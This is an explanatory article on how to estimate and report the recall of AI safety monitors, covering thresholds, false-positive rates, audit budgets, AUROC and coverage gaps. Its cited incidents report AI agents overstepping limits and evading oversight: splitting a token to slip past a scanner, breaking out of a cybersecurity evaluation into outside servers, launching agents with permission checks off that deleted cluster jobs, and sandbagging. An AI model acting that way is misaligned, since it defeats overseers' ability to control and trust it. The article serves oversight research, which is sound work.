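# Estimating and reporting how much misbehaviour AI safety monitors catch

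## What a monitor does and what its recall measures

An AI safety monitor is a program that reads the behaviour or reasoning of another AI system and scores how suspicious it looks. Developers use monitors because AI systems now produce far more work than people can read. The monitor goes through most of it and sends a small share to human reviewers, so its usefulness depends on how much of the misbehaviour ends up in that share. This is hard to measure because developers usually have few real examples to test with, and missed cases don't raise an alarm.

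A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code. An agent asked to repair a failing test in a payment service might repair it but also copy a file of passwords to an outside server. The agent's trajectory is the full record of the job, including each action and its output. A monitor receives the task and the trajectory and returns a suspicion score. Because human time is scarce, a person reads the trajectory only if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that may secretly pursue a goal of their own, uses this setup.

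When the monitor is itself a language model, the score is its answer to a prompt. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) reprints one such prompt, based on the scoring set-up of SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents attempt a hidden side task alongside an ordinary one. The monitor must give a number from 0 to 100, described as a probability, where 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 means no idea either way. It is asked to use the whole range, not only multiples of 5 or 10. A monitor that answered only in tens would have eleven possible scores, so large blocks of trajectories would cross the threshold together. Only the order of the scores matters for deciding which trajectories a human reads, so for that purpose a score of 70 doesn't have to correspond to a 70% chance of misbehaviour.

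The review unit is what one alarm sends to a reviewer, here a whole trajectory. A developer could also score single actions, but some misbehaviour is hard to see at that scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens. The agent split the token into two fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. Every rate in this field is per review unit, so a per-action rate is not directly comparable to a per-trajectory rate.

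Monitors also differ in what they read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists four possible inputs: an agent's actions, its outputs, its activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations, and it takes much less compute to run than a second language model.

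Laboratories now use these tools in their own operations. OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports classifiers meant to detect attempts to escape a test environment, similar classifiers in higher-risk training environments, and after-the-fact monitoring of most other internal agent use.

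### The four outcomes

To put numbers on this, suppose that a company tests the monitor of its coding agent. All figures for this company are invented. It collects 1,000 ordinary trajectories that it believes to be harmless. It also writes eight attack templates and runs each of them five times, which gives 40 trajectories in which the agent really does something forbidden. A trajectory that contains the misbehaviour is a positive, and one that does not is a negative. With the threshold at 70, the test comes out like this:

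| | Positives | Negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 70) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 980 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |

Four ratios come out of the table:

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the monitor flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the monitor flags: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
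- Precision is the share of flagged units that are positives: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The base rate is the share of all units that are positives: 40 of 1,040, or about 3.8%.

Recall and FPR each stay within one column of the table, so they do not depend on how many positives the company chose to put in. Precision mixes the columns and does depend on it. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 trajectories in a week of live use and 10 of them are positives, a base rate of 0.1%. If recall and FPR hold at their test values, the monitor flags 7 or 8 positives and about 200 negatives. Precision is then below 4%, with the same monitor and the same threshold. In general, with base rate b,

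precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR).

The 60% from the test therefore results from the mix of cases in the test, and the company should not quote it as what reviewers will see.

Live traffic is unlabelled, so a developer normally sees only what share of all traffic the monitor flags. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that one of its monitors flagged 1.2% of monitored internal traffic. When positives are rare, the share flagged is close to the FPR (2.07% against 2% in the invented week), but it is not the same quantity, and some of the flags may be correct.

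Recall also doesn't measure what people do with an alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer as a result. A table like the one above would count each of those flags as a catch. It also gives trivial and disastrous misses equal weight. When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour against its new safeguards, it reported that the remaining misses were all of low severity, which a recall figure alone would not have shown. A company that cares mainly about severe cases has to define positives as severe cases before it starts counting.

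### Moving the threshold

The threshold is a choice. Raising it spares the reviewers false alarms and loses positives; lowering it does the reverse. In the invented test the same 1,040 scores give all of the following results:

| Threshold | Positives flagged (of 40) | Recall | Negatives flagged (of 1,000) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 12 | 30% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 85 | 22 | 55% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 75% | 20 | 2% |
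| 50 | 35 | 87.5% | 90 | 9% |
| 30 | 38 | 95% | 300 | 30% |

Each row is an operating point, a pair of recall and FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points for every possible threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the lower left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where the monitor flags everything. If a monitor scored at random, its curve would follow the diagonal between those corners. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply near the left edge, so the monitor reaches high recall while flagging few negatives.

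So a claim that a monitor has a recall of 95% is incomplete without its FPR. The invented monitor also reaches 95%, but it raises an alarm on nearly a third of all harmless work. *Back to Basics* chooses a tolerable FPR, α, in advance, sets the threshold so that at most that share of benign trajectories exceeds it, and then looks for the monitor with the highest recall. How large α can be depends on the audit budget, the number of flagged units that people can review in a given time.

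A curve drawn from a test set is also coarser than it looks. With 40 positives, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of recall, so the curve rises in steps of that height. If one monitor's recall is 5 points higher than another's, it caught only two more trajectories.

### Three meanings of recall

*Back to Basics* formally writes recall as a probability, Pr(s > q | y = 1), the chance that the score s exceeds the threshold q given that the hidden label y marks the trajectory as malicious. The invented company doesn't know that probability and has only a fraction, 30 out of 40. It wants to know a third quantity, how much of its agent's actual misbehaviour the monitor will catch next month. People call all three "recall", so it helps to give them separate names.

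Test-set recall is the fraction the company counted, 75%. If the company made no labelling mistakes, this number has no uncertainty.

Population recall is the fraction of positives the monitor would catch across unlimited runs of the eight templates and every other template the red team could just as easily have written. The 40 positives are a sample from that population.

Live recall is the share of positives in real use that the monitor flags. These positives come from whatever the agent does wrong on real tasks, rather than from written templates.

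Test-set recall can differ from population recall because of sampling error. Suppose the population recall is 75% and the company draws 40 independent positives. In about 19 of 20 such tests the monitor will catch between 25 and 35 of them, so the measured recall can range from 62.5% to 87.5% by chance alone. Chance has a larger effect when there are fewer positives. One of Anthropic's results is 3 out of 3, on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A monitor that catches only half of such models would also score 3 out of 3 in one test out of eight. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the results of several kinds of evaluation when there are fewer than 3 positives. Larger studies have the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests activation probes for Google's Gemini models, reports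 error bars so wide on a number of results that the researchers could not recommend a single probe design.

Population recall and live recall differ because the cases differ, which is usually called distribution shift. The shift can be large even between two test sets. Anthropic ran one monitor on SHADE-Arena conversations selected for stealthiness and on synthetic chains of thought, produced by prompting a model to play a misaligned character. The monitor flagged 96% of the conversations and 72% of the synthetic cases. Part of the gap may come from the review unit, since a conversation has many completions the monitor can flag and a synthetic case has only one. Another cause, according to Anthropic, is that the monitor sometimes passed cases in which the model had considered a bad action in its reasoning and then rejected it. Each figure correctly measures the monitor's recall on its own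 population, but neither population is live traffic.

A developer also cannot close this gap by collecting every kind of failure beforehand. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's long-running agent, for example, failed during internal use in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. The test set lacks the kinds of failure that nobody imagined, so the monitor's recall on them is unknown.

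Even a well-chosen test goes out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested activation probes before and after a released update to the underlying model, keeping the probes and their thresholds fixed. The false positive rate at the fixed threshold changed, although AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives, changed little. The study's main result concerns false alarms, but an update that shifts the scores of negatives may well shift those of positives too, which would change recall at the old threshold.

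Incomplete coverage also lowers live recall, because a monitor catches nothing in traffic it never reads. If the invented company's monitor reads 90% of trajectories and misbehaviour is equally common in the other 10%, a recall of 75% on what it reads becomes 67.5% overall. Anthropic treats the gaps in its own coverage roughly this way, as a fixed reduction in recall, because it thinks its model would probably not seek them out. But misbehaviour can be more common in unread traffic even if the model doesn't seek out the gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the incident began in internal evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running, so their recall on the traffic they did read was irrelevant to it.

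### What a 95% confidence interval covers

A careful developer reports recall with an interval. For 30 catches out of 40, the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The 95% means that if the company drew many fresh sets of 40 positives from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the population recall. The company has only one interval and cannot tell whether it contains the population recall. Saying that population recall has a 95% probability of lying between 60% and 86% requires a further assumption about which values were plausible before the test.

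The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the 40 cases are independent draws. The invented company's cases are not independent, because it ran eight templates five times each, and a monitor that misses a template once will probably miss it again. An interval that accounted for this would be wider than the one the formula gives.

An interval around a recall estimate also doesn't account for wrong labels. Guan and colleagues found this problem in a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Late in a training run, their measure of how well a monitor could detect sandbagging appeared to drop. They looked into it and concluded that they had been computing the true-positive rate on problems where the model only seemed to be sandbagging because of sampling noise, so there was little or nothing for the monitor to find. Even a narrow interval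 around the lower figure would have been an estimate of the wrong quantity.

Selecting the best of several monitors causes a similar error in the opposite direction. If the company tries ten monitors on its 40 positives and reports the highest recall, that figure probably reflects luck as well as quality, and the usual interval doesn't account for the luck. Guan and colleagues had a related problem when choosing which test problems to keep, so they used 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem qualified and the rest to compute its score. The company could split its positives the same way to choose among monitors, but with only 40, few would be left for the final estimate.

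The interval also doesn't account for distribution shift, and more data from the same source wouldn't change that. If Anthropic had run its monitor on a hundred times as many SHADE-Arena conversations, the interval would have narrowed around the monitor's recall on such conversations, somewhere near 96%. The 72% recall on synthetic cases would still have been well outside it.

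## From human review capacity to a false-positive rate

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time just as a real one does, because the reviewer has to read it to find out which it is. A developer therefore works backwards from the audit budget to the highest false-positive rate its reviewers can handle.

Let N be the number of review units in a day, b the base rate, r the monitor's recall, f its FPR and B the audit budget. The day's traffic contains N × b positives and N × (1 − b) negatives. The monitor flags a share r of the positives and a share f of the negatives, so the average number of flags is N × b × r + N × (1 − b) × f. If that total may not exceed B, then

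f ≤ (B − N × b × r) / (N × (1 − b)).

The invented company has since released its coding agent widely, and the agent now produces 100,000 trajectories a day. The company employs five reviewers. Each spends 24 minutes on a trajectory and so reads 20 in an eight-hour day, which means the team can review 100 a day. Suppose that 1 trajectory in 10,000 contains misbehaviour and that the company wants a recall of 70%. The monitor should then flag about 7 of the 10 positives each day. The reviewers can also read 93 false alarms from the 99,990 negatives, so the FPR can be at most about 0.093%. At that FPR, precision is 7%.

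The company doesn't know its base rate, but the answer depends on it less than one might expect:

| Trajectories a day | Base rate | True alerts at 70% recall | Room for false alarms | Highest affordable FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 0 | 100 | 0.100% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 93 | 0.093% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 30 | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 30 | 0.003% |

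As long as positives are rare, B/N is a good approximation of the highest FPR the budget allows, and it can be calculated without the base rate or the recall. It fails when true alerts take up much of the budget. Above a base rate of about 1 in 700, true alerts alone would fill the company's whole budget, and no FPR would be low enough. In the last row, with ten times the traffic and the same five reviewers, the maximum FPR falls to about a thirtieth rather than a tenth, because the additional true alerts also use up budget.

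The formula limits the average number of flags. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) likewise caps the expected number of items sent to people. A company whose flags average 100 a day will exceed 100 on nearly half of all days. If flags arrive independently and the company wants to stay within budget on 95% of days, it should aim for an average of about 85, which lowers the FPR to 0.078%. Real flags tend to come in clusters, such as when one customer runs the same odd job many times, so the average probably needs to be lower still.

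The monitor from the earlier test is not nearly accurate enough for the new traffic. At a threshold of 70, its 2% FPR would produce 2,000 false alarms a day, enough work for a hundred reviewers. At a threshold of 95, the reviewers could roughly keep up with the false alarms, but the monitor's recall at that threshold was only 30%.

### How much people read in practice

The published figures for review capacity are smaller than the invented company's. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, gives Anthropic "a review throughput of roughly thirty summaries per week". Help Net Security's article on the analysis, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, likewise reports that people at Anthropic get through roughly thirty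 summaries a week. The analysis cites Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, but that document describes a pipeline that surfaces around 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher's attention. The number is therefore how many summaries the pipeline sends on. Anthropic may have set it to match the time its researchers have, but the document doesn't call it a limit on what they could read, and a summary is much quicker to read than a transcript.

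Two other documents give comparable numbers. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a language-model monitor on internal coding work that produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive, and a third summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 positives. A security blogger's reading of the company's August 2026 risk report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives a second-hand figure of about 50 trajectories a week for manual review.

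A capacity of 50 reviews a week would be far too small for the invented company if its monitor sent flags straight to people. The company has 700,000 trajectories a week, and at 70% recall the monitor would raise 49 true alerts, leaving room for only one false alarm.

Anthropic's pipeline reduces the review load by filtering flags before people see them. In the version that Anthropic described in April, this second stage discarded 95% of what the monitor had flagged. The discarded flags can include real catches, so Anthropic tested the second stage by inserting five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into a day of traffic. It surfaced four of them, but with so few cases the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 38% to 96%. Anthropic also says that it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. In live use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos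 Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the pipeline did not surface them, probably because the second stage concentrates on other kinds of risk.

Suppose the invented company adds a second stage as well. It keeps the threshold at 70, where the first stage caught 30 of the 40 test positives, and has a slower and more expensive model reread every flagged trajectory. This model keeps 28 of the 30 and rejects a little over 95% of the false alarms. The two stages together then work as one monitor with a recall of 70% and an FPR of 0.093%, and "the monitor" from here on means both. (A test with 1,000 negatives cannot confirm an FPR that low; setting a threshold from benign data is a problem of its own.)

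Staying within the budget takes repeated attention. Carlucci and colleagues point out that as agent use grows, more sessions compete for a fixed analyst budget. They expect developers to respond with small, individually reasonable changes, such as dropping monitoring rules that have never produced a true positive. They based this prediction on published descriptions of how laboratories work and had no operational data to test it. The pressure they describe does follow from the arithmetic, because if N doubles and B does not, the developer has to raise the threshold, leave alerts unread or hire more analysts.

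### A fixed threshold or the top k scores

There are two common ways to use scores to choose which units people read. With a fixed threshold, people read every unit that scores above it, so the workload varies from day to day. With top-k review, they read the k highest-scoring units each day, so the score needed for review varies instead. In the invented company, both methods select the same 100 trajectories on an average day but differ on unusual days.

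Suppose traffic doubles to 200,000 trajectories a day and the base rate stays the same. The fixed threshold now produces about 200 alerts, 14 of them real. If reviewers take alerts in order of arrival and stop at 100, they will see about 7 of the day's 20 positives, so the company's working recall halves to 35% with no change in the monitor. Top-100 review raises the threshold instead. It also misses some positives, but they are the lowest-scoring of those flagged, which for any decent monitor is better than missing them at random. On a day with 20,000 trajectories, the fixed threshold produces only about 20 alerts and reviewers have time to spare. Top-100 review would use that time on lower-scoring cases and probably catch more positives.

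A fixed threshold shows a surge in misbehaviour more clearly than top-100 review does. Suppose an update to the agent raises the number of positives from 10 a day to 1,000, while traffic stays at 100,000. If recall holds, the fixed threshold produces nearly 800 alerts instead of the usual 100, and the company knows within a day that something has changed. Top-100 review still delivers exactly 100 trajectories, so its recall cannot exceed 10%, however good the monitor is. Reviewers would notice the surge because nearly every trajectory they opened would be real misbehaviour, but they could not tell from those trajectories whether there were 100 positives that day or 5,000.

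A company can get most of the benefits of both a fixed threshold and top-k review by keeping the threshold, reading alerts from the highest score down, and recording how many go unread. On days with more alerts than reviewers can read, they read the same trajectories as they would under top-k review, and the unread count measures how many alerts exceeded their capacity.

Top-k review also has a timing problem. The day's 100 highest scores aren't known until the day is over, so a trajectory from the early morning may wait many hours for a reader. Help Net Security puts the delay before review at OpenAI at about 30 minutes. A company that wants faster review has to fill its review slots as alerts come in, so a recall figure computed from the top k of a finished test set describes a procedure it can't follow. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, show the difference for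 intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks in records of a computer's processes, files and network connections. They replayed saved scores in two-hour blocks, as an operator would have received them, with a cap of ten alerts. On one dataset the cap discarded both alerts that pointed to the labelled attack, although four of the five trained copies of the detector agreed on them, because alerts from earlier blocks had already filled the queue. A higher cap recovered them. On another dataset a cap of ten kept both attacks and a cap of five missed both. Moon and colleagues present the first case as a counterexample, not a failure rate, and the two lost alerts belonged to a single episode.

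Tied scores also make a top-k cut partly arbitrary. For one detector, Moon and colleagues calculated how far down the ranking an operator would have to read to reach every labelled attack. The average depth ranged from about 24 alerts to more than 46,000, depending only on how they ordered tied alerts. A language-model monitor that scores mostly in round numbers is prone to the same problem.

### Counting steps or counting trajectories

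The 0.093% in the example is a share of trajectories. A developer who tests a monitor on single commands or replies gets a rate per step, which can greatly understate the rate per trajectory. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of activation probes on agents, makes this mismatch one of its main objections to how researchers report monitors. It argues that false alarms burden operators per task or trajectory, but researchers usually count them per row of the test set.

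Take a harmless trajectory with n steps, and suppose that the monitor raises a false alarm on any given step with probability p. One alarm is enough to send the whole trajectory to a reviewer. A single step passes quietly with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n pass quietly with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, this gives 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. If every trajectory in the invented company had ten steps, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per step would send about 40,000 harmless trajectories a day to five people.

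Steps within one trajectory are rarely independent. An unusual but legitimate job, such as a security test that a customer has ordered, may look suspicious from start to finish and trigger many alarms in the same trajectory. Gao shows that, without any assumption about dependence, the trajectory rate lies between p and n × p (or 1, if n × p exceeds 1). The rate is at least p because an alarm on the first step is enough to flag the trajectory, and it equals p when each trajectory triggers alarms on either all of its steps or none. The upper bound is the sum of the n step probabilities, which counts a trajectory once for every alarm and so is exact only when no trajectory has more than one. For ten steps at 5% each, the trajectory rate could therefore be anything from 5% to 50%. Testing more single steps will not narrow that range, because where the rate falls within it depends on how alarms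 cluster. The developer has to score whole trajectories and count those with at least one alarm.

The upper bound can also be used to get a per-step false-positive rate from a target rate for whole trajectories. If the company wants at most 0.093% of harmless ten-step trajectories to raise an alarm, a per-step rate of 0.0093% is low enough, however the alarms on different steps depend on each other. For 50-step trajectories, the bound gives 0.0019%. These per-step rates are conservative, and if alarms cluster heavily, the company could allow higher ones and gain some recall.

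The FPR also depends on the choice of review unit. If an agent retries a failed task ten times, the company can count each attempt as a unit or the whole task as one. Gao uses sets of ten attempts in one experiment and notes that the resulting rate doesn't apply to a system that runs each task once. Longer units raise both recall and FPR, so a developer who reports recall per trajectory but FPR per step makes the monitor look better on both measures.

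### From the monitor's recall to the system's

Traffic that the monitor never reads and real alerts that reviewers dismiss both reduce the share of misbehaviour that comes to light. The recall of the whole system is the product

coverage × monitor recall × reviewer recall.

Coverage here means the share of positives that occur in monitored traffic. Monitor recall is the share of those that the monitor flags, and reviewer recall is the share of flagged positives that reviewers recognise. If the invented company has 90% coverage, 70% monitor recall and 80% reviewer recall, the system catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 50.4% of misbehaviour, or about 5 of the 10 positives a day. If reviewers read only some of the alerts, the share they read becomes a fourth factor.

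The product is exact only when the company measures each rate on the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose half the positives are blatant and half subtle. The monitor flags 95% of the blatant ones and 45% of the subtle ones, which averages 70%. Reviewers would recognise 98% of blatant cases and 42% of subtle ones. If the company tests its reviewers on an even mix, it will measure a reviewer recall of 70% and calculate a system recall of 44%. But most of the flagged positives are blatant, so reviewers recognise 80% of the positives they receive, and the actual system recall is 50%. Here the mistake underestimates system recall. It would overestimate it if reviewers were strong where the monitor is weak, for example if they easily spotted a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor never sends them.

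Published monitoring coverage varies widely. OpenAI's monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Carlucci and colleagues. At Anthropic, according to the sampling rates that ai.rud.is lists from the August risk report, one monitor covered all extended-thinking output from common agent tools. Another covered 25% of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Later that month, Anthropic announced broader monitoring of internal agents.

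Sampling 0.2% of calls can cover more than 0.2% of trajectories, for the same reason that a false-alarm rate per trajectory can be higher than the rate per step. If each call is sampled independently and an agent makes 100 calls after misbehaving, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Whether that helps depends on how much of the history the monitor is given. The monitor in Anthropic's February report was given all previous actions in the trajectory along with the sampled one, so a late sample could still reveal early misbehaviour. Random sampling can't catch misbehaviour in traffic that the monitoring system doesn't receive. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's use. That employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them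 deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing.

Reviewer recall is the factor developers know least about. Muric and Minton's framework assumes perfect reviewers, which keeps the optimisation simple. A company that reports its monitor's recall as the share of misbehaviour it catches makes the same assumption without stating it. There is some reason to doubt this assumption. In February Anthropic described how its coding tool asks employees to approve commands that are not on a list of permitted ones. This check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic's explanation was that people stop being careful because the overwhelming majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious. However, Anthropic was judging its own staff and gave no miss rate. Employees who approve commands in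 the middle of their own work are also in a different position from a researcher whose job is to look for misbehaviour.

If reviewers do become careless when real cases are rare, their recall will depend on the monitor's precision. In the invented company, 93 of every 100 flagged trajectories are harmless, and each reviewer sees one or two real cases a day. If the base rate were ten times lower, each would see about one a week. Lowering the threshold raises the monitor's recall but also increases the share of flagged trajectories that are harmless, and past some point the reviewers might miss more additional real cases than the monitor newly flags.

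A reviewer's judgment also depends on what they read. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a person who reads an agent's explanation before or alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently, even with plenty of time. They inferred this from how the review process is set up and did not measure it. A reviewer who reads only a model-written summary cannot catch details that the summary omits.

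A company could measure reviewer recall the way Anthropic tested its second stage, by planting known positives. It would put them in the reading list without telling the reviewers which ones they are. It would have to plant only a few, because people who find something more often may well read more carefully than they normally do. Ten extra positives a day among 100 trajectories would more than double the rate at which the invented company's reviewers find something. At one planted case a day, the company would need eight working weeks to collect 40.

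## Why accuracy and AUROC can mislead

The invented company's audit budget allows a false-positive rate of about 0.093%. Evaluations of monitors often report accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of recall at such a rate. A monitor can score very well on both and still catch almost no misbehaviour at that rate.

Accuracy is the share of all review units that the monitor classifies correctly. The company's agent produces 100,000 trajectories a day, of which 10 are positives, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 99,990 correctly, so it would have an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero. The company's real monitor flags 7 positives, misses 3 and raises 93 false alarms. It makes 96 mistakes a day, so its accuracy is 99.90%, which is lower than that of the monitor that never raises an alarm.

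Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. When negatives outnumber positives 9,999 to 1, nearly all possible errors are false alarms, and a monitor that flags nothing avoids them all. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* rejects accuracy for rare classes on these grounds.

### Precision at a given base rate

Precision does not have this flaw, because a monitor that flags nothing has no precision to report. The earlier formula for precision at a base rate b is easier to use as odds:

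precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / FPR) × (b / (1 − b)).

The left side is the number of true alarms for every false one. The likelihood ratio, recall divided by FPR, is how many times more likely a positive is to raise an alarm than a negative. For the company's monitor it is 0.70 / 0.00093, or about 750. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds of 1 to 9,999 gives 0.075 true alarms per false alarm, which is equivalent to the 7% precision calculated earlier. For half of all alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. At 70% recall, that means an FPR of 0.007%, or seven false alarms a day.

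*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half its "high risk" labels to be right. According to published evidence, current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. The same bound applies to any classifier, including an AI monitor. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot help, because it leaves their order unchanged and so cannot improve the available combinations of recall and FPR.

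Precision can be much lower in live use than in a test, as work on detecting agents hijacked by attackers shows. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent trajectories from five domains such as banking and email. One detector was a logistic regression that used counts of the tools an agent called and ten features of its behaviour. They fixed its threshold on training data and tested it on 831 attacked and 825 harmless trajectories. It had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%, which give a precision of about 80% on that test set. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, precision would be 0.4%.

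Most published tests contain far more attacks than that. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or anomalous agents. In test sets that mixed positives and negatives, between 16% and 86% of samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the studies varied the share. The audit was not a systematic review, so other evaluations may do better. If a study reports both recall and FPR, readers can correct for the share of attacks by putting a different base rate into the formula. They cannot do this if the study reports only precision or the F1 score, which combines precision with recall.

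Even with the right base rate, the formula needs an FPR measured on traffic similar to what the monitor will see. The same logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless trajectories but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", which are harmless trajectories that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The invented company's 0.093% likewise holds only for the kind of harmless work it tested on.

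### What AUROC averages

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. The company's original test had 40 positives and 1,000 negatives, which make 40,000 positive-negative pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs that the monitor ranks correctly. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

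AUROC is also an average over thresholds, because it equals the average recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula, in which AUROC is 1 minus the average share of negatives that score above each positive.

Joining the five operating points from the company's test with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94. Of that, 0.68 comes from thresholds at which the monitor would flag more than 30% of harmless work, or over 30,000 trajectories a day. The range of FPRs the company can tolerate, up to roughly 0.1%, contributes 0.00015. That range could contribute at most about 0.001, because it covers only a thousandth of the horizontal axis. A monitor that caught no misbehaviour at FPRs up to 0.1% and all of it at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 0.999.

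### Three monitors with an AUROC of 0.95

That last monitor is contrived, but ordinary-looking scores can produce much the same effect. Suppose that the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of positives a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.95 requires m = 1.645 × √(1 + s²). An FPR of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, and recall there is Φ((m − 3.09) / s).

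Three monitors differ only in how widely the scores of positives spread. For s = 1, m is 2.33; for s = 2 it is 3.68; for s = 0.5 it is 1.84. All three have the same AUROC, but their recall differs:

| FPR | Recall, s = 0.5 | Recall, s = 1 | Recall, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| 30% | 99.6% | 96% | 94% |

At an FPR of 10%, the two monitors catch almost the same share of positives. At 0.1%, which is close to the company's limit, the monitor with s = 2 would catch about six of the ten positives each day, while the one with s = 0.5 would catch one every 16 days.

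With s = 0.5, every positive gets a moderately high score. Nearly all of them outrank a typical negative, but hardly any outrank the highest-scoring harmless trajectory in a thousand. With s = 2, many positives score far above any negative, and some score so low that no reasonable threshold would catch them. The low scorers reduce recall at high false positive rates, and the high scorers compensate by raising it at low false positive rates. The company should prefer the monitor with s = 2, although the cases it misses may all be of one subtle kind.

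Real scores are rarely normally distributed, and scores from 0 to 100 cannot be exactly normal. But AUROC and recall at a given FPR depend only on the order of the scores, so the figures also hold for any scores that could be transformed into these distributions without changing their order.

### AUROC and recall in tests of monitors

Gao measured both AUROC and the share of positives caught for activation probes. One task was to recognise high-stakes inputs, and the other was to predict from a request whether a language model would refuse it. Gao set each threshold on separate data so that the FPR would stay below 5% with 95% confidence, then kept it fixed for the test. On the high-stakes task, monitors that combined activations with features of the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of positives. On the refusal task, they had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%.

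Cautious thresholds explain part of the shortfall, since the FPRs on the test data were 0.7% and 2.4%, well under the permitted 5%. But they don't explain most of it in the refusal task, where Gao removed the safety margin for the activation-only probe and its recall at the 5% setting rose only from 72% to 75%.

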